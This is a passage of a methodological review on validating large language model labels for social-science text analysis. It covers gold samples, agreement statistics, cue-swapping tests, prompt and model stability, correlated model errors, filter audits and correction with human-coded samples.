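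Many configurations produced a false result, but in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diets, the same configuration did not do so on the next model released. In a test announced in advance, seven configurations had produced a false result on the preceding model, and only one did so on the new model, Grok 4.20. The proposed remedy is for researchers to fix their whole procedure in advance and run the final analysis on a model that does not yet exist. Rerunning a study on its original model is a poor substitute, because a configuration chosen for its result will probably give that result again.

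The diet figure is less impressive than it looks. The test used 100 pairs of days, and a model guessing at random would pick the second day at least 53 times in about 31% of attempts. It would then fail to repeat the result 69% of the time, close to the 72.7% that Thomas and colleagues found. They note that a conventional significance test would require 59%, and report that the protection remained substantial in several stress tests. The review task is better evidence because random variation around a true value of zero can't explain its false results.

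Card also questions the hypotheses. About half of the 2,361 came from splitting texts automatically, for example by length or by whether they contained a certain word. Few researchers would compare such groups, and the splits make differential error more likely because a model may react to the word that defines the groups. Large, well-known differences, such as those between Republicans and Democrats on divisive issues, should be much harder to hide.

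A separate replication that tested the findings of real studies got a similar result. According to an online summary, Yang, Wang, Zhou and Xu (2025) relabelled the data of 14 political science papers from leading journals with 15 models, producing more than 300 million labels. The original conclusions changed 37% of the time. The models' labels matched the original ones more often when the text stated the evidence explicitly than when labelling required inference. In posts about the study, Yang (2025) adds that changing the prompt's format had a small effect and that including examples helped only marginally.

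The estimates in that replication also varied widely, with a standard deviation 1.9 times their mean. A few poor models may account for much of this spread. Card describes the estimates in one of the replication's charts as mostly clustered, with some extreme outliers, and some of the 15 models had only 4 billion parameters.

Because of the significance threshold, Baumann and colleagues count a false positive if the human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and the model's labels give 0.04, even though the two estimates may be almost identical. They therefore tested whether the two estimates differed significantly from each other, and for GPT-4o they did in 61% of the wrong conclusions. The other 39% may include many borderline cases where the model's labels were about as good as the human ones. But the estimates differed significantly in 28% of the conclusions counted as correct.

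Card suggests making more use of random splits, where any difference between the groups is due to chance. These would be a good way to measure how often someone who tries many configurations can find a false positive. But they would reveal little about a single configuration's differential error, because its mistakes would differ between the groups only by chance. Even a badly biased labeller would therefore produce false positives only about 5% of the time.

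The study's finding that human agreement did not predict the risk is also limited, because agreement scores varied little. Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the annotators disagreed, so most of the tasks with a known agreement figure had a perfect score.

Error rates may be lower today, probably most of all because the models tested are old. The strongest was a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and GPT-5 has since done much better than older models in labelling tests by Asirvatham and colleagues. Better labels should reduce the risk, although the gains were already slowing among the models tested. Llama's risk fell by almost 14 points from 1 to 8 billion parameters, but by only 5 from 8 to 70 billion.

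## Comparing the model's labels with human coding

Baumann and colleagues could count wrong conclusions because they had human labels for every text. A researcher using a language model usually has none, so people have to label a gold sample first. The sample's value depends mainly on which texts it includes and whether the coders labeled them without seeing the model's answers.

### Drawing the sample and choosing a prompt

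The researcher starts with a codebook, because the coders and the model need the same rules. The researcher then draws texts at random, or draws a set number from each group or period the study will compare (a stratified sample). Two or more people label every sampled text independently, then settle their disagreements. Fang and colleagues advise deciding in advance how closely the model must match these labels for the study's purpose, so that nobody lowers the standard after seeing the results.

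If a researcher tries several prompts on the same texts and keeps the one with the best score, that score is partly luck and will tend to overstate the prompt's accuracy. A fair estimate requires texts that weren't used to choose the prompt. Suppose ten prompts all have a true accuracy of 85%. On 100 texts, their scores will vary with a standard deviation of about 3.6 points, and if their errors are independent, the best will score about 90%. Real prompts tend to fail on the same texts, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it doesn't disappear.

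Fang and colleagues therefore split the gold sample into three parts: 10–20% for experimenting freely, 40–60% for choosing from a fixed list of prompts, and the remaining 20–30% for one final test. Lin and Zhang (2025), in *The Risks of Using Large Language Models for Text Annotation*, suggest two separate random samples of at least 100 to 200 texts each, one for choosing the prompt and one for reporting the results.

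These sizes suit common categories better than rare ones. If a class makes up 5% of 500 coded texts, the final test in the three-way split will contain only five to eight texts from that class. A researcher with a rare class might do better to try fewer prompts and keep more of the sample for the test.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest way to compare two sets of labels is raw agreement, the share of texts that have the same label in both. It misleads when a class is rare. If 5% of posts are hostile, a model that answers "not hostile" every time will agree with a perfect coder on 95% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

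κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement one would expect if the coder and the model each gave out their labels at random, in the same proportions as before. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. The model that never finds hostility gets 0.

Kappa still depends on how common the class is. The table shows one model, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 3.2%, on two collections.

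| | 5% of posts hostile | 50% of posts hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 96% | 88% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 89% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.65 | 0.77 |

The model is equally good in both collections, but raw agreement is higher in the first and kappa is higher in the second. A kappa from a balanced gold sample is therefore a poor estimate of the kappa in an archive where the class is rare. The two error rates from the sample are better estimates of those in the archive.

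In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) coded how computational linguistics papers describe their human evaluations. In a training round on five papers, their coders matched the lead authors' labels on 81% of yes-or-no questions and 69% of multiple-choice questions. Kappa was nearly the same for both, at 0.51 and 0.52 respectively, because two people agree by chance more often when there are only two possible answers.

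Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to several coders, missing labels and ordered scales:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e.

D_o is the disagreement between labels for the same text, and D_e is the disagreement between labels picked at random from the whole pool. Fang and colleagues calculated alpha for their first prompt on ten of the student conversations scored from 0 to 2. The model matched the expert on three and was one point too high on the other seven. The average squared difference was 0.7 for the same conversation (D_o) and 0.9 for random pairs (D_e), so alpha was 1 − 0.7/0.9, or 0.22.

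Fang and colleagues read the cases and found that every error was in the same direction, which alpha alone would not have shown. They also found a likely reason in one of the model's explanations, in which a goal was praised for being measurable and actionable, although the codebook's only criterion was specificity. Revising the prompt eventually raised alpha to 0.894. Researchers should report the error rates for each class and each group alongside alpha or any similar summary statistic.

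### How many texts a gold sample needs

A sample of 200 texts sounds respectable, but at a prevalence of 5% it contains only about 10 hostile posts. If the model finds 8 of them, the estimated true positive rate is 80%, with a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 10) ≈ 0.13,

or 13 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 94%. A group that wrote a fifth of the texts supplies about two hostile posts, so the estimate for that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

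Detecting differential error takes far more coding. Suppose the model finds 80% of one group's hostile posts and 70% of another's. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, a researcher needs about 290 hostile posts from each group. If 5% of posts are hostile, the researcher must read about 5,800 random posts per group, which defeats much of the purpose of using a model.

The same sample has 190 harmless posts, so a false positive rate of 3% has a standard error of only 1.2 points. When hostile posts are rare, this small uncertainty affects their measured share more than the larger uncertainty in the true positive rate does. Changing the false positive rate by 1.2 points moves the measured share by about 1.2 points, while changing the true positive rate by 13 points moves it by less than 0.7.

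A sample large enough to measure overall accuracy may still be too small to measure accuracy on a rare class. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025), a study of how English speakers use the verb "consider", recommends a margin of error of one percentage point. For a model that is 96% accurate, this takes about 1,475 texts from a very large collection. If 5% of the texts belong to the rare class, the sample would contain only about 74 of them.

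Researchers often add texts to the validation sample that probably belong to the class of interest. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), a language model had assigned about 10% of open-ended responses to that class. The validation sample combined 100 random responses with 100 others chosen partly by the model's labels, and the paper reports agreement for the random half separately. Each coder found only 9 to 13 positive cases in that half, so its intervals were wide. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) instead aimed for about 100 held-out documents per class, which gives an 80% rate a standard error of 4 percentage points. But it had only 21 documents for one class, politicians shifting blame.

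*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) found 92.4% agreement between a model and one human annotator on a deliberately balanced sample. The paper rightly warns that this figure is not the model's accuracy in the whole population, since the balanced sample no longer resembles that population.

The distortion can be large when researchers use the model's labels to choose which texts people code. Suppose that a model flags 700 of 10,000 posts as hostile, and people code 100 flagged and 100 unflagged posts. They find 60 hostile posts among the flagged ones and 1 among the unflagged ones. In these raw counts, the model found 60 of 61 hostile posts, or 98%. But each unflagged post in the sample represents 93 posts, while each flagged post represents only 7. The weighted counts are 420 hostile posts found and 93 missed, which gives a true positive rate of 82%.

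Even the weighted estimate is imprecise, because it depends on very few posts. If the coders had found three hostile posts among the 100 unflagged ones instead of one, the estimate would have been 60%, and if they had found none, it would have been 100%. Most of the coding effort should therefore go into posts the model did not flag, although reading them is tedious and turns up few hostile posts.

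### What leading journals publish

Few studies come close to this standard. Desai and colleagues, who looked at how researchers handle refusals, also examined validation in the same 27 papers, which they had found by searching 2,143 papers published in eight leading social science journals between 2022 and September 2025. The 27 papers contained 50 measurement tasks. They reported no validation for 8 of these tasks, 5 of which supplied data for a main analysis. Some papers checked one of their measurements but not others.

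Researchers usually checked the model's labels by comparing them with existing measurements of the same concept, as they did for nearly 40 of the tasks. Most of these comparisons used human labels, but the quality varied. Some papers did not report how well their coders agreed, and others reported only low or moderate agreement. One gold sample consisted of 50 posts out of 68,000. If a class made up 5% of posts, that sample would contain two or three examples of it.

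For 16 tasks, researchers compared the model with other software, either instead of or in addition to human coders. Eight of these comparisons used a ready-made tool, such as a program that counts emotional words, and in six of those eight the researchers had not tested the tool on their own material. If the model is also untested, agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right.

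Of the 42 tasks with any validation, 28 had only one kind. Desai and colleagues recommend combining several kinds, and illustrate them with a survey in which people describe how safe their neighbourhood feels.

| Kind of validity | What the researcher asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Convergent | Do the labels match accepted measurements of the concept? | Compare them with the researchers' own labels |
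| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Look at the overall distribution of labels |
| Content | Do the labels cover the whole concept? | See whether they include traffic as well as crime, if the definition does |
| Discriminant | Do they measure a related concept instead? | Test answers that complain about the area but mention no danger |
| Predictive | Do they match outside facts? | Compare them with the presence of working street lamps |
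| Hypothesis | Do they behave as theory expects? | Relate them to how close-knit the neighbourhood is |

The discriminant check seems the most useful addition, because it directly tests for concept substitution and needs only a few dozen well-chosen texts. Hypothesis validity is less trustworthy. A model that rates statements as friendlier to immigrants when they are attributed to the Greens will reproduce the expected difference between parties, and the researcher may take this as proof that the labels are good. An expected result supports the labels only if the model couldn't have produced it by relying on a stereotype.

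The journals' record may have improved since, as these papers were among the first of their kind. Human coding elsewhere is often poorly documented too. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined 2,667 human annotation tasks in computational linguistics papers from 2018 to 2025 and found that the papers often left out how annotators were trained and how well they agreed.

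### How models compare with human coders

Enthusiasm for models as coders began with two comparisons that strongly favoured them. In 2023, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli found that ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowd workers on four samples of tweets and news articles, at a thirtieth of the cost. Törnberg then compared GPT-4 with experts and crowd workers on political tweets. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) reports that GPT-4 was more accurate and more consistent than either group.

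Models did worse on harder tasks. Lin and Zhang compared GPT-4 with a well-known hand-coded dataset on American protests. The model was 84% accurate in deciding whether a news article mentioned police at the event, but only about 50% accurate in placing the size of the protest in one of six ranges. Choosing a neighbouring range counted as a complete error, so the second figure overstates how far off the model was. Its answers about size were also less stable. Over 25 identical runs on 200 articles, a measure of consistency was 0.93 for police presence and 0.52 for size. Haman's review also cites recent work in which models fell well short of human coders on ethnographic texts, even for features on which people agreed strongly.

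In the broadest recent comparison, Nakamura and colleagues, 13 models and 165 crowd workers coded texts from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts chosen at random from each. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. All but one older, weaker model agreed with the researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with each other, and much better than the crowd workers did.

The models and the crowd workers also disagreed more on the texts that divided the researchers. This suggests that many apparent model errors come from unclear texts or rules. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that quality alone gives little reason to prefer careful human coders.

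Some features of the design made it easier for models to match people. The three researchers were not specialists in all 14 subjects, and they did not discuss difficult cases because the models couldn't join in. Coders in a normal project train together, which usually raises their agreement. GPT-5.5 also helped write the codebooks, which were drawn from the published articles, although a further test with three original codebooks gave similar results.

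The study is still good evidence that current models can apply a written rule about as reliably as a trained reader. It is weaker evidence about comparisons between groups, because 100 texts per study are too few to detect whether the model's errors differ from one group to another.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues found something similar when they had models extract details from research papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an alpha of 0.606 with the final human labels, while the human coders reached 0.585 with each other. This comparison slightly favours the model, because labels that people have discussed and corrected contain fewer slips than one person's first attempt. But the model was also at about the human level when compared separately with the coders' original labels.

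Higher agreement figures need to be read with the source of the reference labels in mind. In Haman's benchmark, the best cheap models agreed with the reference on 97–99% of 1,000 short posts about academic research. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts, then labelled them along with Claude Opus 4.1. Haman kept only the posts that all three models labelled the same way, then checked the labels himself. The result shows that cheap models can now reproduce the clear judgements of expensive ones, which is useful when choosing a model, but it doesn't show how either would compare with people on real posts, where many cases are unclear.

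### When the human labels are wrong

Card's objection that some of a model's "errors" may be corrections applies to any gold sample. Suppose 50 of 1,000 posts are hostile, and a coder finds 45 of them but also marks 3% of the harmless posts, about 29, as hostile. A model that labeled every post correctly would flag only 45 of the coder's 74 "hostile" posts, so its measured true positive rate would be 61%. Having several people code each text and discuss their disagreements removes many of these coding mistakes.

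Discussion does not remove a bias that all the coders share. Kunilovskaya and colleagues cite studies in which people's demographic background affected what they found offensive, and their social and political attitudes affected what they labelled as sexist. If the coders and the model both read African American Language as angrier than standard English, kappa will be high, but the results will still show a false difference between groups. Cues can bias people as well as models, as party names did with the Austrian coders. Researchers can hide these names from both the coders and the model, and include coders who know the dialect or community under study.

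Some supposedly human labels may come from a model. Lin and Zhang cite a 2023 estimate that about 30% of workers on one crowdsourcing platform used language models for annotation tasks. Comparing a model's labels with a gold sample from such workers would partly measure how well one model agrees with another.

Human coding is still necessary. A person can explain a label, notice a gap in the codebook and say that a text is impossible to judge. The biases of coders from different backgrounds also partly cancel out, whereas a single model applies the same bias to every text in the archive. When the human and model labels differ, the researcher should reread the text and the codebook rule before deciding which label is wrong.

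Nakamura and colleagues suggest using disagreement between several models to choose which texts people should review. This finds unclear rules efficiently, but it will miss texts on which all the models make the same mistake, so a random sample is still needed to measure error rates.

### Coders who see the model's answer first

Many projects save effort by showing people the model's label and asking them to correct it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 crowd workers. Their main material was 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and Covid-19 vaccination, with a codebook of 20 themes. Five people coded each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some workers coded unaided, while others saw GPT-4's suggestions as a list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or as answers already highlighted.

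| | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GPT-4's labels that the coders also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's average F1 score against the coders' labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Excerpts labelled "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

The second and third rows give the figures for the plain list. GPT-4's answers were the same in both columns, so its score rose only because the human labels changed. A team that built its gold sample this way would have reported much better performance for the model.

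The suggestions would also have changed the findings. "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest of three personal motives for vaccination when people coded unaided, but it tied for second place when they saw the list. Agreement among the coders also rose. All five agreed with GPT-4 on 8% of its labels without help and on 38% when the interface had highlighted them. They agreed more partly because they had all seen the same suggestions, so their agreement is weaker evidence of reliable labels than researchers normally take it to be.

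Some of the shift may have been an improvement. Twenty themes are hard to keep in mind, and a suggestion can remind a coder of one that fits. The experiment had no independent expert labels, so it could not separate reminders from undue influence. Crowd workers may also be easier to sway than specialists, and the themes left a lot of room for interpretation. But the suggestions did not make coders faster, though some of the added time went to an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Coders did feel more confident, which would make any undue influence harder for them to notice.

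It is safest for people to code the gold sample before they see a model's answers. If they later need to compare two sets of labels, they can do so without knowing which source each came from. In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), three experts saw a model's label and the reference label for each of 101 texts in random order. Hiding the source prevents experts from deferring to it, but still limits their attention to two answers, both of which may be wrong.

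A model's suggestion is easier to check when it is a fact with a source. In *Can AI Research Tools Help Code Data About Restrictions on Religion?*, Majumdar and Bestvater (2026) describe two experiments at the Pew Research Center, which rates religious restrictions in 198 countries and territories every year. Five trained coders normally spend about four months on this. Two of them judge each law, policy or event independently and then reconcile their answers, but the coders spend most of their time searching documents. The experiments therefore used AI tools that cite their sources to do the searching.

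In the first, between December 2024 and February 2025, Google's NotebookLM received Pew's standard sources for 2021. It had to find and summarise the evidence on every codebook question for Germany, Iceland, Jamaica, Nigeria and Singapore, and on selected questions for eight more countries. In the second, in July and August 2025, Nexis+ AI searched a database of news articles for evidence about eight countries, without a starting list of sources.

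Pew's staff checked every citation and compared each tool's summaries with data that people had coded in earlier years, before the tools could influence the coders. Checking a citation can reveal an event that the tool invented or misread, but only the earlier coding can reveal one that it overlooked. In the news search, an event that the tool reported but the earlier data lacked was not necessarily a mistake, because the original coders had used only the standard sources for most questions. Someone had to read the article and decide whether the tool was wrong or the coders had missed the event.

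## Tests that vary the input or configuration, and audits of discarded items

A gold sample is usually too small to show whether a model's error rates differ between groups, and it contains only texts that passed the search and the filter. Researchers can study group differences by changing the text or the configuration and checking whether the labels change, which takes little or no human coding. Someone has to read a sample of the excluded texts to find out what the search and the filter left out.

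### Changing one cue

A matched-pair test works on the researcher's own texts. A script makes two versions of each text that differ only in one cue, such as the author's party, and the model labels both with the prompt and settings that the study will use. Unless the codebook treats the cue as evidence, both versions should get the same label, so nobody needs to know which label is right. With "hostile" counted as 1 and "not hostile" as 0, the effect of the cue on text i is

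dᵢ = label with cue B − label with cue A.

The test result is the average of dᵢ over all n texts, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the dᵢ divided by √n.

Suppose the model labels each of 400 posts twice, once under each party's name. It calls 24 posts hostile only under party B's name and 8 only under party A's, and gives the other 368 the same label both times. Changing the name from A to B therefore raises the share of posts labeled hostile by (24 − 8)/400, or 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 6.7. If the study's main finding is a 5-point gap between the parties, the names could account for most of it.

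Running the model several times on each version reduces random noise but does not increase the number of texts tested. Törnberg asked each question 50 times about 15 pairs of introductions, averaged the answers for each text, and tested the 15 differences. Treating all 750 repetitions as separate evidence would have made the results look far more certain than they were. He left out refusals, which is reasonable when they are rare, but researchers should also compare the refusal rates of the two versions, since a cue can affect whether the model answers.

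Anyone who tests many cues will find some effects by chance. Törnberg's names experiment involved 2,964 tests, and about 148 would have been significant at the 0.05 level even if no name had any effect. He used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/m. It then counts the k smallest p-values as significant, and on average no more than about 5% of these findings should be false.

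Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, used matched names to reveal an error that a gold sample would probably miss. They wrote short texts about ordinary people and gave each person either the name of one of 995 celebrities or an invented name. Some texts mentioned only a hobby, such as singing in a choir, so the correct label for the person's occupation was "cannot determine". GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the celebrity's real occupation in 17% of these texts when they used a celebrity's name, and never did so when they used an invented one. Across occupation, age and country, 354 of its 359 unsupported labels were true of the celebrity, so a coder who recognised or looked up the name might well have marked them as correct.

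Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did not make this mistake, and all three models' labels matched the text when it contradicted information about the celebrity from their training data. The effect on GPT-5.6 Luna's occupation labels rose from 17 points to 26 when the prompt warned that inaccurate annotators would be removed, and to 29 when it promised a bonus for definite answers. A matched-pair test therefore has to use the study's exact prompt.

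Wang and Song explored the data on 300 of the celebrities, fixed their hypotheses, and then tested them on the other 695. Among the first 300, GPT-5.6 Luna rated job applicants with famous names and thin profiles 0.36 points higher for leadership on a ten-point scale. Among the other 695, the difference was 0.15 points and not significant after correction. Other researchers who search through many cues should likewise test their findings on new texts.

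A simpler version of the test is to label each text with and without its names and compare the two labels. Using the label assigned without names wherever the two differed raised GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy from 96.5% to 99.9%. Real names can carry useful context, so in a real study someone should read the texts whose labels differ.

Researchers can vary the codebook in the same way. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations*, 2026) swapped the label definitions in three sets of political texts and found that models rarely followed the new ones. The test is harsh because it gives familiar words unfamiliar meanings, but the result suggests that a category's name can influence a model more than its definition does.

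### Changing the prompt, the model and the version

A stability test repeats the labelling with other configurations that a reasonable researcher might have chosen. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated*, wrote 20 prompts with the same meaning, each asking a model what type of answer a question called for, such as a number or a place. Even with the models' randomness set to zero, accuracy still ranged across the prompts from 55% to 81% for GPT-4o mini and from 39% to 76% for a small Llama model.

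Liu also measured how often two prompts gave a text the same label. Taking a majority vote over ten prompts raised average accuracy by about 9% and reduced the variation in this agreement by about 90%. Part of that reduction comes from overlap, because two sets of ten prompts drawn from the same 20 share about five. Voting can't remove an error that most of the prompts produce.

The broadest recent test on political texts comes from McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Magic Words or Methodical Work*. They ran six downloadable models on four tasks, and a different model did best on each. Common advice about prompts was unreliable too, as these examples show:

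| Task | Model | Change to the prompt | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How close climate impacts seem in speeches | Llama 3.1 | Describe the model as an expert | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| The same | Llama 3.1 | Ask for step-by-step reasoning | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| The same | DeepSeek R1 | Add examples | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Tone of economic news | DeepSeek R1 | Ask for step-by-step reasoning | 0.71 | 0.47 |

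These are some of the largest swings, but the climate figures are less reliable than they look. Only about 112 of the 1,037 sentences mentioned climate impacts, and the judgement of how close the impacts seemed applied to about 45 of those. The models also ran at their default settings, which include some randomness. The practical lesson still holds, because nobody could have predicted from the general advice which changes would help.

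A change in F1 does not show how the study's conclusion would change, so the researcher should run the whole analysis with each configuration. If twelve configurations put the gap in hostility between two parties at 2 to 9 points, the results support the claim that one party is more hostile, but not a precise figure of 6 points. The researcher should fix the list of configurations in advance and report every result. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) plots all its estimates on one chart and separates them by how often each method failed to return a usable answer.

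Tests should also include later versions of a model. In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) describe how Barrie, Palmer and Spirling repeated the same labelling tasks over several months. The labels varied enough to affect estimates and their statistical significance, although labels from a Llama model run on the researchers' own computer varied less than those from human coders. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera suggest checking whether a repeated result falls within a margin set beforehand, such as two standard deviations from the original average.

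### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

A stable result can still be wrong. In three runs of one task, Gemma 4's F1 score stayed between 0.512 and 0.514, which is consistent but not very good.

Different models can also agree on a false conclusion. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera used ten configurations of language models to label tweets by American legislators as civil or uncivil. In all ten sets of labels, Republicans were more uncivil than Democrats, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. Human labels showed Democrats to be more uncivil, but a researcher who had run all ten configurations without those labels would have called the models' finding robust.

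The human coders might have been the biased ones. A smaller model, RoBERTa, gave nearly the same estimate as they did, but it was trained on their labels, so its estimate is not independent evidence for theirs. Agreement among the ten configurations could not show which side was right.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera also measured how far the models' errors overlapped. On average, two language model configurations both mislabelled 52% of the tweets that at least one of them mislabelled. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 13%. Two of the five configurations used the same model, which inflates the overlap a little, but the overlap was higher (63%) in a second dataset where all five models were different. Ambiguous texts and mistakes in the human labels probably explain some of the overlap.

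Shared errors greatly reduce the value of a unanimous vote. Suppose three models each label 80% of texts correctly on a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, their unanimous labels will be right about 98% of the time. If instead all three mislabel the same 15% of texts, and their remaining errors are independent, their unanimous labels will be right only about 83% of the time, slightly more often than one model's labels.

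*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among those that share a developer or a base model. Product names can hide these connections. McLaren and colleagues discovered only after odd results that two of their DeepSeek models were built on Llama. Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement because it shows that at least one of them is wrong.

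### Rebuilding a text from its label

*Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, proposes a test for researchers who have no human labels they trust. It checks whether a model can rebuild a passage from its label. If the model labels a bank's report "negative", it then writes 100 new negative passages with a similar subject, style and length. An embedding program measures how closely these resemble the original. The label fails if the original resembles the new passages less than nearly all newly written negative passages resemble each other.

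Two further checks guard against circular reasoning. The model must give at least 90% of its own new passages the label they were written for. Passages written for different labels must also differ enough from each other.

The test is good at exposing vague categories. On a five-point scale, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote "mostly negative" passages and then gave only 5% to 7% of them that label. The test also rejected a label that wrongly described a bank report as discussing investments. But the margins can be small. The "negative" label for the same report passed with a similarity of 0.623 against a threshold of 0.620.

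Hansen then applied the test to 200 sentences from financial news. The test accepted 82% of the model's labels where human annotators had agreed and 68% where they had not. The model's labels matched the human labels in 92% of cases in the first group and 65% in the second. Some of the model's labels passed the test even though they differed from the human label, "neutral". Hansen argues that these labels reflected news that could move a share price. That is plausible for several of the sentences, but the test can't prove it, because it measures whether the model's answers are consistent with each other.

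Hansen acknowledges that the test would miss errors that cancel out, as when a model swaps positive and negative both when it labels texts and when it writes them, but she considers this unlikely. A consistent misconception seems a more realistic danger. If a model associates a dialect with anger, it may label calm posts in that dialect as angry and then write "angry" posts that resemble them, and such labels could pass all three checks. The test also does not work for categories such as hate speech if the model refuses to write examples. Passing the test is therefore a reason to continue with a label, but it does not replace a gold sample or a matched-pair test.

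### Auditing what the filter rejected

None of these tests shows what a filter threw away. To estimate that, a researcher draws a random sample of the rejected items and has people read them without seeing the model's scores. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, sets out the calculation:

missed items = rejected items × share of the sample that is relevant,

recall = relevant items kept / (relevant items kept + missed items).

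Suppose a filter rejects 100,000 posts, and 3 of a random 300 of those turn out to be relevant. The filter then missed about 1,000 relevant posts. If people have confirmed that 4,000 of the posts it kept are relevant, recall is about 4,000/5,000, or 80%.

An estimate based on three posts is very uncertain. The usual formula for a confidence interval puts the number of missed posts between about −130 and 2,130, although the number cannot be negative. The method Webber recommends, which accounts for the lopsided uncertainty of small counts, gives roughly 280 to 2,640 missed posts and a recall between 60% and 93%. With 12 relevant posts in a sample of 1,200, the estimated recall would still be 80%, but the range would narrow to about 70% to 88%.

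Finding no relevant items in an audit is also weak evidence that the filter works. If none of the 300 posts had been relevant, the filter could still have missed about 1,000. *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026), a literature review that used a language model for screening, found no relevant papers in an audit of 150 rejected records, although nine had looked promising. The reviewers then checked all the remaining rejections in which the model had reported only medium confidence, and recovered 12 papers.

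Researchers sometimes describe a sample of 385 items as having a "margin of error of 5%". *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), a critique of the software lawyers use to search documents, points out that this margin does not apply to recall. If 5% of a collection is relevant, 385 random items will include about 19 relevant ones, and recall is estimated from only those. If recall is 80%, its margin of error is about 18 points.

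A study that compares groups needs a separate estimate for each. The same 300 posts might divide like this:

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant posts kept | 3,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Posts rejected | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Rejected posts sampled | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Relevant posts in the sample | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Estimated missed posts | 333 | 667 | 1,000 |
| Estimated recall | 90% | 60% | 80% |
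| 95% interval for recall | 66–99% | 32–88% | 60–93% |

The filter seems to treat group B much worse, but the intervals overlap widely, and one more or one fewer relevant post would change that impression. The audit is a reason to sample more rejected posts from both groups before comparing the groups. Refused items should be sampled separately, since they may be more relevant than the rest.

### Texts the search never found

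An audit of rejected items covers only what the search retrieved. In *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a second reader checked 122 of 591 excluded papers and restored seven. The review estimates that its screening kept 98.6% of the eligible papers, but notes that this figure does not account for papers its searches never returned.

A random sample of the whole source would reveal those, but it requires a lot of reading when relevant texts are rare. If one post in 1,000 is relevant, someone would have to read 5,000 posts to find about five.

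A check that takes less work is to run a second search that does not use the keywords, such as one based on embeddings or on accounts known to discuss the topic. If the second search finds 200 relevant posts, and the keywords found 120 of them, the estimated recall of the keywords is 60%. This assumes that the 200 posts are typical of all relevant posts. Both searches tend to find the posts that are easiest to find, so the true recall is often lower.

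A second model can also check the rejected items, but this will uncover only the mistakes that model can detect. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), four workflows all rejected the same 209 records. A later run with GPT-5.4 kept 13 of them, two of which deserved a full reading.

### What to record

Others can repeat these tests only if they know exactly what the researcher ran. McLaren and colleagues ask researchers to report the model's name, version and size, the full prompt, any examples in it, the randomness settings and the hardware. They also ask them to report any quantisation, which compresses a model to use less memory, because a compressed copy may give different answers. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera add the date of access and the number of repeated runs. They warn that some names for hosted models, such as those ending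 in "latest", switch to new versions without notice.

These details describe the final configuration, but a reader also needs to know about the ones the researcher abandoned. If a researcher tries 40 prompts and reports only one, the study is misleading even if it describes that prompt perfectly. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 45 questions for people who use models as evaluators. The questions cover which models, prompts and configurations the researcher tested, whether the study reports those results, and what made the researcher stop testing.

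McLaren and colleagues' list does not include refusals, which are easy to lose. Researchers should save the model's raw answers as well as the labels, so that others can count the refusals and distinguish them from formatting errors. For the curation steps, they should keep the search terms, every relevance score, and the identifiers of rejected items, because nobody can audit the filter later without them.

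Software can do most of this automatically. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026), a browser tool for literature reviews, logs every screening run with its model, settings, prompt version, inclusion criteria and time. Such a log also includes runs that a researcher might otherwise forget to mention.

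## Correcting estimates with a small human-coded sample

Researchers can use a gold sample to correct a model's estimates as well as to measure its accuracy. If people code a random sample of the texts, the average difference between their labels and the model's shows roughly how far off the model's overall estimate is, and the researcher can add that difference to the estimate. This kind of correction leaves the individual labels unchanged, but it can make a share, a gap or a regression coefficient based on them correct on average.

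### Adding back the average error

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe the simplest version. Let m be the model's label for a text and h the human label, each either 1 or 0. The model labels all N texts, and people code a random n of them. Then

corrected share = average of m over all N texts + average of (h − m) over the n coded texts.

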